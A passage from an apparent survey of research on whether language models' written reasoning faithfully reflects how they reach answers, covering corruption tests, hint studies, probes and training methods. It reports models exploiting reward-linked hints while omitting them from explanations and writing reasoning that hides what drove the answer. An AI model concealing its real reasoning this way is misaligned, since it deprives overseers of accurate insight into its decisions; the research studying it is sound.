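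On word problems, an average of 1.00 means a model copied the altered result every time, and 0.50 means it never did. DeepSeek-R1, Kimi k1.5 and Doubao all averaged 1.00. OpenAI's o1 copied the result about a third of the time, for an average of 0.67, and o3-mini averaged 0.50. Telling DeepSeek-R1 that its previous thinking was wrong lowered its average only to 0.83, and telling o3-mini the same thing raised its average to 0.75. Forcing DeepSeek-R1 to begin its reply by saying that the earlier thinking was incorrect lowered its average to 0.50. The test used only six word problems, so it shows that the effect exists but not how common it is.

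Differences between the edits may explain why models copied these results while QwQ rejected most of the conclusions that Xiong and colleagues planted. A single wrong digit in a 15-digit number is hard to notice and takes a long calculation to check, but a wrong option is easy to notice when it follows a long argument for another option. Cui and colleagues also put the altered text in the prompt, where a model may treat it as information from the user.

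### When the stated answer hides the reasoning

In many corruption tests, a model that only copies the stated answer can appear to rely most on the last steps of the reasoning. Garcia (2026) points out in *The Last Word Often Wins* that worked solutions in popular mathematics datasets usually end with a line such as "The answer is 24". If corrupting the end of a solution also changes that line, a model that only copies the line will get the question wrong.

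Garcia gave Qwen2.5-3B worked solutions to GSM8K problems and corrupted the first, middle or last third. Accuracy was 97% with intact solutions and 6% with none, so the model needed the solutions. It was 98% with the first third corrupted, 97% with the middle third corrupted and 21% with the last third corrupted.

The control removed only the sentence that stated the answer. Corrupting the last third then lowered accuracy by 4 points, from 96% to 92%, instead of by 76 points. Corrupting the middle third now had a slightly larger effect than corrupting the last.

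This control works less well for some other models. Removing the answer line cut Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 60.6% to 27.3% before any corruption, and one choice of replacement text made the model put minus signs in front of its answers. Garcia therefore also looked at the 76 problems that this model solved both with and without the answer line. On these problems, corrupting the last third lowered accuracy by 97.4 points with the line and 10.5 points without it.

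A second experiment varied the steps and the stated answer separately:

| Steps | Stated answer | Qwen2.5-3B accuracy | Qwen3-8B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong | Right | 95% | 98.7% |
| Right | Wrong | 40% | 35.3% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2% | 4.7% |

The stated answer has a much larger effect than the steps. But when the stated answer is wrong, correct steps still raise accuracy by 38 points for the smaller model and 31 for the larger one.

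The position of the wrong answer matters too. Qwen2.5-7B followed it 59% of the time when it came at the end of the solution, but only 2% of the time when it came in a header before the question. The models also copied answers from solutions they had written themselves. Qwen2.5-3B followed the wrong final line in 69% of its own solutions, about as often as in solutions written by others.

Garcia stopped Qwen2.5-3B partway through its own solutions and asked for an answer. The model was right 2% of the time after one step, 14% after two, 27% after three and 56% after the complete solution. So it needed its steps to find the answer, but once a solution stated an answer, it mostly copied that answer. Cheng and colleagues found much the same when one model read another's thinking text.

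The confound weakens any claim about which part of an explanation matters most, unless the researchers checked where the answer was stated. Garcia gives the example of Lanham and colleagues' corruption test. When he repeated their approach with his own data and Qwen2.5-3B, the last steps seemed most important, but they no longer did once he removed the answer line. The confound has less effect on Lanham and colleagues' comparison between algebra and school science, which mainly reflects how many questions the model could answer without an explanation.

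It is also unclear how much the confound affects large models. Qwen2.5-7B followed 100% of the wrong stated answers, Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) followed 30%, and Qwen2.5-32B followed 1%. Garcia tested nothing larger, while Lanham and colleagues' model had 175 billion parameters. Size isn't the only factor, since Qwen3-14B is about the same size as Phi-4 but followed 48%.

The same confound complicates the results on edited conclusions. R1-7B followed a conclusion stated without an argument 76.8% of the time when it answered immediately, but one with an argument only 39.1% of the time. Its high score probably comes from copying the last stated answer, so even high draft-answer consistency doesn't show that a model used the reasoning. Garcia recommends that any corruption test measure accuracy without the explanation, record where the answer appears, and corrupt every part of the explanation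 separately.

### Hints that the explanation leaves out

Researchers can also change the prompt instead of the explanation. They ask a multiple-choice question with and without a hint that points to a particular option. If the model switches to that option when given the hint, the hint probably caused the switch, and an explanation that doesn't mention it leaves out part of the cause. Such an explanation usually argues for the hinted option on other grounds, so checking whether it contradicts the answer wouldn't reveal the omission.

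*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested whether models mention the hints they use, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favored an option, or metadata that listed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. For a group of hints that included an answer obtained through unauthorized access, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for DeepSeek-R1. The explanations that left out the hint were longer on average, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

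Anthropic also trained models in settings where a hint pointed to a wrong answer and choosing that answer earned a reward. The models learned to exploit the hints in more than 99% of cases, but in most of the settings they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. In one example, a medical question was about what increases cancer risk, and the hint pointed to fish. The model wrote a long argument for fish without mentioning the hint.

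Other studies have found very different rates, even for the same model. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that DeepSeek-R1 described the influence of a hint 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. *Lie to Me* tested 12 open models and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8% when a Claude Sonnet model judged the explanations and 94.8% with another method. Estimates for DeepSeek-R1 run from 39% to 95%, depending on the hints, the questions and the judge. Chua and Evans tested reasoning and ordinary models in the same way, so their comparison is more informative than any single rate.

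The rate also depends on which text counts as the explanation. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched for words related to the hint in 10,506 responses in which the 12 models had followed a wrong hint:

| Where the words appeared | Share of responses |
|---|---|
| Thinking text and visible reply | 32.4% |
| Thinking text only | 55.4% |
| Visible reply only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

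A user who sees only the reply would miss the hint in about two-thirds of these responses. In the most extreme case, GPT-OSS-120B, the thinking text contained the words in 93% of 819 responses, but the replies never did.

Keyword searches make mistakes in both directions. They miss hints that a model describes in other words. But the keywords here include common words such as "source", "pattern" and "consistent", which could easily appear by chance in thousands of tokens of thinking text, so the true share of responses with no acknowledgment may be higher than 11.8%.

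Anthropic acknowledges that hint tests have a narrow scope. The questions were multiple-choice, and the models could often answer them without much reasoning. A model that needs its thinking text to solve a hard problem may be less able to leave out what it relied on. Also, omitting the hint doesn't make an explanation false. The hint might make one option seem more plausible, and the model might then honestly give the arguments for that option. The explanation would still be incomplete, because the model would have chosen a different option without the hint.

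### Opposite questions with the same answer

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem without hints or edits in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*. They asked models pairs of questions, such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", in separate conversations. One answer should be yes and the other no, but models sometimes argued for yes both times or no both times.

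One pair of questions is about the Ajay River in India and Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern, and correctly answered no. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it argued that places on different continents aren't meaningfully south of one another, and again answered no. It answered no in 198 of 200 responses to the first question and 126 of 200 to the second. Each explanation supports its answer, so a reader can notice the inconsistency only by comparing responses to both questions.

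The main test had 4,834 pairs and 15 models, with 10 responses to each question. The researchers called a pair unfaithful only if it met three conditions:

- Accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- Across all questions of that type, the model's answers leaned toward yes or toward no by at least 5 points.
- The question the model did worse on was the one whose correct answer went against that leaning.

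These conditions exclude most pairs where the model was only guessing. GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, at 13.49%, followed by Claude 3.5 Haiku at 7.42%. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 0.37%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's was 0.14%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate was 1.84%, but it fell to 0.04%, or two pairs, when the model could think for up to 1,024 tokens. With a limit of 64,000 tokens, the rate rose slightly because the model sometimes invented reasons for questions it had previously declined to answer.

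The explanations supported the favored answer in different ways. Some changed the facts, such as by giving two release dates for the same film. Others changed the standard of comparison, as in the river example. A smaller group used the same reasoning for both questions but failed to reverse the answer, which is an ordinary contradiction.

Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that a question's wording might affect which facts a model recalls, and that those facts might determine its answer. In that case the explanation would be faithful, even though the recalled facts were wrong. They think it more likely that the model leans toward yes or no and writes an argument to fit, because its internal activity partly predicts this leaning before it starts to reason. They call their evidence preliminary, and it doesn't rule out that both processes occur. An untuned Llama model had a higher rate (3.25%)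 than a tuned one (2.09%), so the leaning doesn't come only from training models to please users.

### Measuring when the answer is settled

Researchers can also look for the answer in the model's internal activity. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried three ways to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B partway through their thinking text. The first used a probe, a small classifier that predicted the answer from the model's internal activity. In the second, called forced answering, the researchers stopped the model and had it answer immediately. In the third, a separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and either gave the answer it pointed to or indicated that it did not yet point to one.

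On MMLU questions, the probe and forced answering were accurate almost from the start, long before Gemini could find an answer in the text. On GPQA, all three methods started near chance and improved together. The paper measures this as the difference between how fast the probe's accuracy rises and how fast Gemini's does, where zero means that they rise together. The difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA for DeepSeek-R1, and 0.435 and 0.227 for GPT-OSS-120B.

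A reasoning model often settles on an answer to an easy factual question early, then keeps writing as if it were undecided. On harder questions, it often settles on the answer as it writes. Stopping the models once the probe was confident cut token use by up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA, with similar accuracy. Some of the thinking text does seem to reflect real uncertainty, because backtracking and sudden realizations appeared almost only in responses where the probe's prediction also changed sharply.

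Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, compared when a model commits to the right answer with when that answer appears in its text, step by step, in nine models on seven benchmarks. They used a logit lens, which converts a model's internal activity at a given layer into probabilities for the next token, and treated the model as committed once the right answer's probability passed 0.3. A step counts as aligned if the model has committed and the answer has appeared, or if neither has happened yet.

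On average, 61.9% of steps were aligned. The rate varied much more between benchmarks than between models. It ranged from 91.6% for R1-7B on MMLU-Pro to 4.4% for Qwen2.5-32B on ProsQA, a set of planning problems. In the most common type of mismatch, 58.0% of those detected, a step barely changed the internal probability because the model's answer was already settled.

These steps seem to contribute little. Replacing their text changed accuracy by 0.2 points, which could be due to chance. Cutting the text off at one of these steps gave accuracy 7.8 points higher than cutting it off at a random step, but these steps may come later on average, when the model has more text to work with. In another test, the researchers removed the part of the model's internal activity that represents the answer. In a sample of 20 problems, the most effective of several settings changed whether the final answer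 was right in 55% of cases, so this activity does affect the output.

The 61.9% measures timing, using the right answer rather than the answer the model eventually gives. If a model never finds the right answer, internally or in writing, all its steps count as aligned. The text check looks only for the right answer's appearance, so a model that mentions it as one possibility among several may count as having reached it.

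The two papers' findings seem to conflict on when the text is least informative. Boppana and colleagues found the largest gaps on easy questions, where thinking text usually adds little. Li, Yang and colleagues found that alignment tended to be lower where explaining first raised accuracy more. The correlation was −0.42, but this depends heavily on ProsQA and isn't statistically significant when calculated from ranks. Garcia's results on arithmetic fit Boppana and colleagues' account better, since fewer than 5% of the eventually correct answers were available after the first step.

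An explanation may have helped even when the model settles on an answer before stating it. The answer may depend on the first half of the explanation but not the second. The model can also settle on an answer early and then check it, and the check matters if finding a mistake would have changed the answer.

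## Reducing contradictions by checking answers and by supervised training

When a model answers a question, developers can rule out contradictions between its explanation and its answer by taking the answer from the explanation alone or by running the explanation as a program. Voting and reliability checks make a contradictory response less likely to supply the final answer, but they don't make any individual response more consistent. Supervised training can make answers depend more on explanations, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular response will be free of contradictions.

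### Taking the answer from the explanation alone

A second step that isn't given the question can't bypass the explanation. Withholding the question lowered accuracy by a little over two points in the e-SNLI pipeline, and the results from Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest a larger drop on commonsense questions. The method needs one short extra generation, or none if a program copies the stated conclusion. As the first section showed, the method lowers accuracy if the original answer is right more often than the stated conclusion when the two contradict each other.

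The guarantee depends on how reliable the reader is. If the explanation never reaches a conclusion, the reader has to guess. If it states a conclusion that its steps don't support, the reader may copy that conclusion, as Garcia's smaller models usually did. The answer then agrees with the stated conclusion, but the explanation contradicts itself.

### Running the explanation as a program

In *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023) replaced the reader with software. A language model translates the question into ordinary-language comments and code. A deterministic solver, which always gives the same output for the same input, runs the code. If a question says that a parking lot has 3 cars and 2 more arrive, the model writes a comment for each subquestion and a line of Python that answers it. The last line adds the two numbers, and the Python interpreter returns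 5. For questions about family relationships, the solver applies rules such as "the son of one's daughter is one's grandson".

Lyu and colleagues give an example of what can go wrong without a solver. John has 13 Lego sets, sells some for $15 each, buys eight $20 games and has $5 left, and the model must work out how many sets remain. Its explanation ends with a total of $200, and its answer is 0. The right answer is 2, since John needed $165, or 11 sets. They point out that 0 never appears in the explanation. But the model's explanation assumes that John sold all 13 sets, which would leave none, so the answer may have come from that assumption. A program would have needed a line to compute the number of sets left, which a reader could have checked.

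With Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, the method beat ordinary chain of thought on 9 of 10 datasets. The relative gains were 6.3% on mathematics problems, 3.4% on planning, 5.5% on questions that combine several facts and 21.4% on family relationships. A relative gain of 6.3% on an accuracy of 70% would be about 4.4 percentage points. The improvement fits Sprague and colleagues' finding that software usually carried out a model's plan better than the model did.

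The guarantee covers only the step from code to answer. Lyu and colleagues don't claim to know how the model produces its translation, and in their main experiments nothing forces the comments to match the code. A comment could describe an addition while the code subtracts, and the answer would then contradict the comment. The solver also can't check facts the model supplies. To decide whether an apple sinks in water, the model writes that an apple's density is 0.75 grams per cubic centimeter, and the solver compares this with water's density of 1. If the model wrote the wrong density, the solver could return a wrong answer that still follows from the code. *Logic-LM* (2023), which applies the same idea to logic problems, likewise guarantees faithful reasoning only if the model formulates the problem correctly.

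*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists three weaknesses of such systems. A small mistake in translation can change the result, the formal version can lose information needed for a solution, and the solver's search can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Recent systems try to reduce the first two. *Adaptive LLM-Symbolic Reasoning via Dynamic Logical Solver Composition* (2025) describes a system that can write a problem in the formats of four kinds of solver, so it doesn't have to fit every problem into one formal language. The system in *Symbolic-Neural Soft-Logic Reasoning* (2026) starts with strict logic and relaxes it when the translation contains errors or the question has no unique formal answer. This lets the system answer more questions, but the answer then no longer follows from the code alone.

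### Voting over several explanations

A model that samples its output may contradict itself in one run and not in the next. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced a method that samples many explanations, 40 in its main experiments, and returns the most common answer. If aᵢ is the answer in sample i, the result is

â = argmaxₐ Σᵢ 1[aᵢ = a]

The share of samples that end in answer a estimates p(a | q), so voting finds the answer the model is most likely to give, averaged over its explanations. Despite being called self-consistency, this method compares answers only with each other, not with their explanations.

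Voting should remove contradictions that are rare and partly random, such as Claude Sonnet 4's in the Novel Operator Test. It can't help when a model gives the same contradictory answer most of the time, as it might with a memorized value.

The gains can be large, but achieving them can take many tokens. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues, 2026) measured both the gains and the tokens used on competition mathematics and olympiad-level science. The last column gives the number of tokens needed for 99% of the improvement.

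| Questions | Model | One sample | Majority vote | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | GPT-OSS-120B | 78.9% | 90.0% | 189,000 |
| AIME 2025 | Nemotron3-30B | 90.2% | 96.7% | 1.2 million |
| AIME 2025 | Ministral3-14B | 34.5% | 57.6% | 6.9 million |
| HMMT, February 2026 | GPT-OSS-120B | 58.9% | 76.0% | 1.8 million |
| FrontierScience-Olympiad | GPT-OSS-120B | 33.8% | 50.0% | 2.5 million |

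### Does the explanation lead back to the same answer?

Iwase and colleagues reduce the number of tokens needed by giving some votes more weight. For each sample, they keep the first 75% of the text and have the model write the rest again. If the model reaches the same answer both times, that answer gets a weight of 1. If the two answers differ, each gets a smaller weight, 1/8 in the version that saves the most tokens.

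Suppose five samples give 12 three times and 15 twice, and the correct answer is 15. Ordinary voting returns 12. When the model rewrites the endings, both samples that gave 15 give it again, while the three that gave 12 now give 12, 15 and 9. The total for 15 is 1 + 1 + 1/8 = 2.125, and the total for 12 is 1 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1.25, so the weighted vote returns 15.

The method works because right answers come back more often than wrong ones. This was true for all 20 combinations of five models and four benchmarks. For GPT-OSS-120B on the science problems, right answers came back 66.0% of the time and wrong ones 22.3%. The difference was smallest for Nemotron2-9B on the same problems, where the rates were 45.0% and 37.5%.

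A simple case shows how much this can help. Suppose a question has only two possible answers and the model's first answer is right with probability π. Let r_C be the chance that a right answer comes back and r_W the chance that a wrong one does. When a sample's two answers differ, both get the same weight and cancel out. With enough samples, the weighted vote is therefore right if

π · r_C > (1 − π) · r_W, or π > r_W / (r_C + r_W)

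With GPT-OSS-120B's rates on the science problems, the threshold is about 25%, whereas ordinary voting needs π above 50%. Real questions have more possible answers, and the rates vary between questions, so this is only a rough guide.

Across the 20 combinations, the weighted vote needed a median of 4.6 times, and up to 21 times, fewer tokens than ordinary voting to get 99% of its improvement. It didn't help Nemotron3-30B on AIME 2025, where a single sample was already right 90.2% of the time and voting could add little.

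The method gives less weight to contradictions that arise by chance near the end of a response, because the model probably won't repeat them, but it doesn't check for contradictions. A wrong answer that the model repeats every time keeps its full weight. On AIME 2025, GPT-OSS-120B repeated 61.7% of its wrong answers. In some of these cases, the wrong answer was probably already in the first 75% of the text, so the model only had to copy it.

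### Rejecting answers with unreliable explanations

Another approach is to trust an answer less if its explanation looks bad. Ye and Durrett tried this with InstructGPT. On their synthetic questions, the model answered first and then explained its answer. A program went through the model's five most probable answers and accepted the first whose explanation matched the text of the question. Accuracy rose from 52.4% to 74.8%.

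The explanations helped even though InstructGPT generated them after its answers, too late to influence them. Explanations generated in this order nearly always agreed with the answers, so an explanation for a wrong answer usually contained a made-up fact. Whether the explanation was factual therefore matched whether the answer was right 89.6% of the time, compared with only 57.2% for whether the explanation agreed with the answer.

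On real text, a program can't check facts so easily, so Ye and Durrett measured how many of the explanation's words also appear in the passage. They combined this score v with the model's answer probabilities p:

p̂ = softmax(W[p; v] + b)

W and b are weights learned from a small number of labeled examples, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. On e-SNLI, with 128 labeled examples, accuracy rose from 59.4% to 68.5%. Adjusting the probabilities without the explanation score gave 65.4%, so the explanations account for about 3 points of the 9-point gain. With 32 examples, the explanation score made no difference.

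On HotpotQA, the system uses the adjusted score to choose which questions to decline. Ye and Durrett measured its average accuracy as it answered a growing share of the questions, starting with those it was most confident about. With 64 labeled examples, adjusting the score raised this average from 64.4 to 68.8 without changing the answers themselves.

Word overlap is a poor test for contradictions. InstructGPT's explanation about George Atzerodt and Andrew Johnson would score well because it gave both birth dates correctly, even though the answer contradicted it. A false explanation that agreed with its answer would score lower. The method improves accuracy because, at least for this model, false explanations are a better sign of wrong answers than contradictions are.

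### Rewriting the explanation after the answer

A model can also criticize and rewrite its own explanation. Whether this can improve the answer depends on the order. In SR-NLE, a method from Wang and Atanasova (2025), in *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, the answer comes first. With M for the model, f for feedback and k for the round, the procedure is:

a = M(q)

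r₀ = M(q, a)

fₖ = M(q, a, rₖ₋₁)

rₖ = M(q, a, rₖ₋₁, fₖ)

The model produces the answer *a* once and keeps it fixed in every later step, so accuracy can't change. If the answer is wrong, the model can only improve its explanation. This may still be useful, since an explanation that reveals the real reason for a mistake helps a person notice the mistake.

The feedback is either a written critique or a list of the five words in the question that mattered most to the answer. To test faithfulness, the researchers inserted an adjective or adverb into the question. If the answer changed but the explanation didn't mention the inserted word, they counted the explanation as unfaithful. The table gives averages for four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on three datasets:

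| Explanation | Unfaithful |
|---|---|
| First version | 54.81% |
| Most typical of 20 samples | 49.74% |
| After three rounds of written critique | 47.58% |
| After three rounds, words chosen by the model when asked | 37.23% |
| After three rounds, words chosen from the model's attention | 36.02% |

The test favors the word lists because an inserted word that changed the answer is likely to be on the list, and an explanation passes simply by containing that word, even if it describes the word's effect incorrectly. Explanations also became longer with each round, which gave them more chances to include the word. Length can't be the whole reason for the improvement, because the written critiques produced longer explanations than the word lists but smaller improvements. With written critiques, three rounds take eight calls to the model instead of two, and most of the improvement comes in the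 first round.

### Training with damaged explanations

Between 2022 and 2024, several research groups tried to train models to use their explanations when answering. Ordinary training rewards a model for the right answer regardless of how it reached that answer, so the model may learn to answer from the question alone. These groups added training examples in which the explanation was damaged or argued for a different answer.

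PINTO, from Wang, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *PINTO*, uses two models. GPT-NeoX, an open model with 20 billion parameters, writes an explanation for each answer choice. A much smaller T5 model with 220 million parameters reads the question, the choices and one explanation at a time, and scores the matching choice. Only the T5 model is trainable, and its loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, has two parts:

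L = −log P(a* | q, R) − Σₐ Q′(a) · log P(a | q, R′)

Here a* is the right answer and R is the set of explanations. In R′, the researchers either hide the explanations or replace 30% of their tokens with random ones. Q′ gives most of the probability to the right answer but spreads some over all the choices. The first term teaches the model to answer correctly, and the second teaches it to be less confident when the explanations are missing or garbled.

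The table compares PINTO with the same pipeline trained on the first term alone. LAS, from Hase and colleagues, measures how much an explanation helps a reader predict the model's answer.

| Questions | Accuracy, no explanations | Accuracy, first term only | Accuracy, PINTO | LAS, first term only | LAS, PINTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 58.68% | 59.48% | 61.67% | 18.75 | 24.22 |
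| StrategyQA | 58.12% | 57.11% | 60.87% | 1.50 | 3.35 |
| OpenBookQA | 55.85% | 56.65% | 58.85% | 17.03 | 18.02 |
| QASC | 35.58% | 37.50% | 37.82% | 37.91 | 38.98 |

PINTO improved both measures on every dataset, but the second term is a weaker requirement than it seems. It trains the model to still favor the right answer when explanations are garbled, only less strongly, so the model can meet that goal and keep answering from the question. When the researchers gave PINTO explanations written for a different question, accuracy on CommonsenseQA fell by only 2.62 points. Explanations had added 3 points, so the wrong ones removed most of that benefit without misleading the model much further.

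### Training the answer to follow a different explanation

SCOTT, from Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SCOTT*, goes further by training a model to change its answer. GPT-NeoX acts as a teacher and writes explanations for a smaller student, a T5 model with 3 billion parameters that learns to write an explanation and then an answer. The student's loss is

L = −log P(r, a* | q) − log P(a′ | q, r′)

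where r is an explanation for the right answer a*, and r′ is an explanation that the teacher wrote for a wrong answer a′. Given the same question, the student has to answer a* after r and a′ after r′. The question alone can't tell it which answer to give. The examples do carry a label, however, that marks them as factual or counterfactual, so the student could in principle learn to follow the explanation only when it sees the counterfactual label.

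The researchers also changed how the teacher writes. At each step, it picks the token t with the highest value of

log P(t | q, a*) + log [P(t | q, a*) / P(t | q, a′)]

Both probabilities also depend on the prompt and the text so far. The second part favors words that become more probable when the teacher is given the right answer. When asked why someone with back pain wouldn't enjoy picking strawberries, the teacher originally wrote that the back is not a fruit. With the new rule, it wrote that the spine supports the body. People judged that 63% of the new explanations supported the answer, up from 48% of the original ones.

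SCOTT's students were about as accurate as those with ordinary training and had higher LAS scores. But the paper's formula for LAS is only the difference between a reader's accuracy with and without the explanation. It doesn't average leaking and nonleaking explanations separately, which is the adjustment LAS is named for. The new writing rule favors words tied to the answer, so answer leakage may account for part of the increase in LAS.

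A test with damaged explanations gives better evidence. A student trained on human explanations was slightly more accurate than the others, but replacing half the tokens in its explanations lowered its accuracy on CommonsenseQA by only 1.1%, so it was mostly ignoring them. The same change lowered the accuracy of SCOTT's students more. Making a student use its explanation may therefore slightly reduce its accuracy when it could often answer from the question alone. Larger students were more accurate but less faithful, probably because they could answer more questions without an explanation.

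### FRODO's separate modules

FRODO, from Paul, West and colleagues (2024), in *Making Reasoning Matter*, trains one model to write explanations and another to answer. The writer learns from pairs of explanations by GPT-3, one correct and one that is irrelevant or leads to a different answer. It uses direct preference optimization, which raises the probability of the better text in a pair relative to the worse one:

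L = −log σ(f(r, q) − f(r′, q))

The function f measures how much more probable an explanation is under the writer now than before this stage of training, and σ maps the difference to a value between 0 and 1.

The answering model has three losses, each with its own weight. The first is −log P(a* | q, r), for giving the right answer after a correct explanation. The second is −log P(a′ | q, r′), the same term that SCOTT uses. The third is

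max(0, 1 − [h(q, r, a*) − h(q, r′, a*)])

where h is the model's score for the right answer before conversion to a probability. This loss is zero once the right answer scores at least 1 higher with the correct explanation than with the altered one. The formula printed in the paper has a plus sign in place of the first minus, which would push the scores the wrong way, so it is probably a misprint.

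The table compares FRODO with ordinary training on explanations, for two sizes of T5:

| Questions | 770 million, ordinary | 770 million, FRODO | 3 billion, ordinary | 3 billion, FRODO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 63.6% | 68.4% | 65.1% | 82.1% |
| QuaRel | 77.7% | 83.4% | 84.2% | 93.5% |
| OpenBookQA | 65.5% | 70.2% | 73.3% | 80.1% |
| QASC | 59.4% | 64.2% | 72.0% | 75.9% |

The 17-point gain on StrategyQA may be so large because the ordinary 3-billion-parameter model was an unusually weak comparison. Two models with 7 billion parameters gained only 2.1 and 3.7 points on the same questions.

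The researchers measured how much answers depended on the explanation by replacing it with one for a slightly different question, such as whether Poseidon resembles Neptune when the original question was about Vulcan, and recording how far accuracy fell. On StrategyQA, the drop was 32.2 points with ordinary training and 39.9 with FRODO. On QuaRel, it was 29.2 and 31.2. When FRODO was trained without the loss on wrong answers, the drops were 34.6 and 28.7, so that loss accounted for most of the increase over ordinary training. A model that starts out more accurate has more accuracy to lose, which may explain some of the difference.

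FRODO therefore improved both accuracy and dependence, but it required generating altered explanations and training two models, one of them in two stages. A drawback of greater dependence is that the model will also follow a bad explanation. When Paul and colleagues gave GPT-4 altered steps for mathematics problems, it often treated them as wrong and still reached the correct answer. Their measure scores this behavior as low dependence, but most users would prefer it.

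### What later work has kept

PINTO, SCOTT and FRODO trained models with at most 7 billion parameters on one dataset at a time. PINTO and FRODO also used separate models for explaining and answering, whereas a reasoning model, like SCOTT's student, does both in one continuous output. Altering explanations has lasted better than these designs, mainly as a way to test models. Xiong and colleagues changed the conclusions of thinking texts in 2025, and Garcia varied the steps and the stated answer separately in 2026, but neither study trained a model on the altered texts.

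Developers can still reduce contradictions in supervised training by choosing which examples to use. Qwen3's developers removed responses whose thinking text didn't match the summary after it, which requires no special loss. *Symbolic-Neural Soft-Logic Reasoning* gets its examples from a solver and can translate the solver's formal reasoning into short, ordinary-language explanations for training. Other recent work shares SCOTT's goal of making an answer follow from its explanation, but pursues it by rewarding agreement between the two during reinforcement learning.

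## Reinforcement learning on answers alone and rewards for agreement

In reinforcement learning, a model writes its own responses, and training makes those that receive a high reward more likely. Developers often use an answer-only reward, which checks the final answer and the format but not the reasoning, because a program can check these with little computation. An agreement reward also rewards the model when its explanation supports its answer.

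### How GRPO scores a group of responses

Most of the models below learned through group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each training question, it works as follows:

1. The model writes a group of responses, often 8 or 16, each with an explanation and an answer.
2. A program gives response i a reward rᵢ, such as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
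3. The reward becomes an advantage Aᵢ, which compares the response with the rest of its group:

   Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

4. Training raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one.

Older methods train a second network to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO saves memory by using the group's average reward instead, and it gives every token in a response the same value, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. The original version of GRPO also has a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving far from an earlier version of itself.

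*Agon* (2026) points out that an answer-only reward gives two responses with the same answer the same advantage, however they reasoned. The table below shows an invented group of four responses, with the last column giving their advantages if agreement adds 0.5 to the reward.

| Stated conclusion | Final answer | Reward | Advantage | Advantage with agreement bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 1 | +1 | +1.34 |
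| Wrong | Right | 1 | +1 | +0.45 |
| Right | Wrong | 0 | −1 | −1.34 |
| Wrong | Wrong (the same) | 0 | −1 | −0.45 |

The probability of a whole response has two parts:

log p(r, a | q) = log p(r | q) + log p(a | q, r)

GRPO raises or lowers the probability of the explanation and the answer together. When a right answer follows a wrong conclusion, training makes that explanation more likely and also makes the right answer more likely after it, which teaches the model to ignore what it wrote. When a wrong answer follows a right conclusion, training discourages both the contradiction and the correct reasoning.

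This reward can still favor good explanations if they lead to right answers more often than bad ones do. But if the model answers equally well whatever it writes, the reward doesn't favor one explanation over another. The agreement bonus favors explanations that match the answer. As the table shows, it also ranks a response whose reasoning and answer are both wrong above one with correct reasoning and a wrong final answer.

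### Contradictions that persist during training

Cao and colleagues looked for this drift in four Qwen models that read both images and text, with 2 to 7 billion parameters. They trained the models with GRPO on spatial questions, mathematics with images and visual puzzles, using a reward based only on the answer. They then collected about 719,000 responses to the training questions from versions of the models saved early, midway and late in each run. GPT-5 labeled whether the explanation in each response agreed with the answer.

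Inconsistent responses appeared in all these settings. They were more common on mathematics and puzzles than on spatial questions, where a model can often get the answer directly from the image. They persisted throughout training and often became more common. In one example from a later test, a trained model produced an argument that a trailer was closer to the camera than a traffic cone, then gave the correct answer, "traffic cone".

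That example fits the earlier finding that when the final answer and the stated conclusion did not match, the final answer was right more often. But if the comparison includes responses with no stated conclusion, part of that difference arises simply because a missing conclusion can't be right. A rising mismatch rate could also mean that explanations became vaguer, not that more of them pointed to a different answer.

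*On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (Zhao, Shah and colleagues, 2026) also reports that agreement fell as accuracy rose in the team's own training runs. The team then took five published models, all trained by reinforcement learning from the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and started their thinking text with a false statement about the image. The models that best kept their accuracy were also the most inconsistent. Some gave the right answer while their thinking text still asserted the opposite. Overruling a bad explanation improves accuracy, so rewarding only the answer may encourage it.

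### GRPO-CARE: explanations that make the right answer likely

In *GRPO-CARE*, Chen, Ge and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to watch a video filmed from a person's point of view and choose what that person should do next. After training with ordinary GRPO, the Qwen model gave an explanation that sufficiently supported its answer in only 57.9% of responses, as judged by GPT-4.1. In one case, the model suggested moving the ball to the golf tee in its explanation but chose hitting the ball with the club as its answer.

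Their remedy uses a second copy of the model, called the reference model, which changes slowly. Every ten steps, its weights move 0.5% of the way toward those of the model in training. For each response with a right answer, the reference model reads the question and the explanation, and the software averages the probabilities it gives to the answer's tokens:

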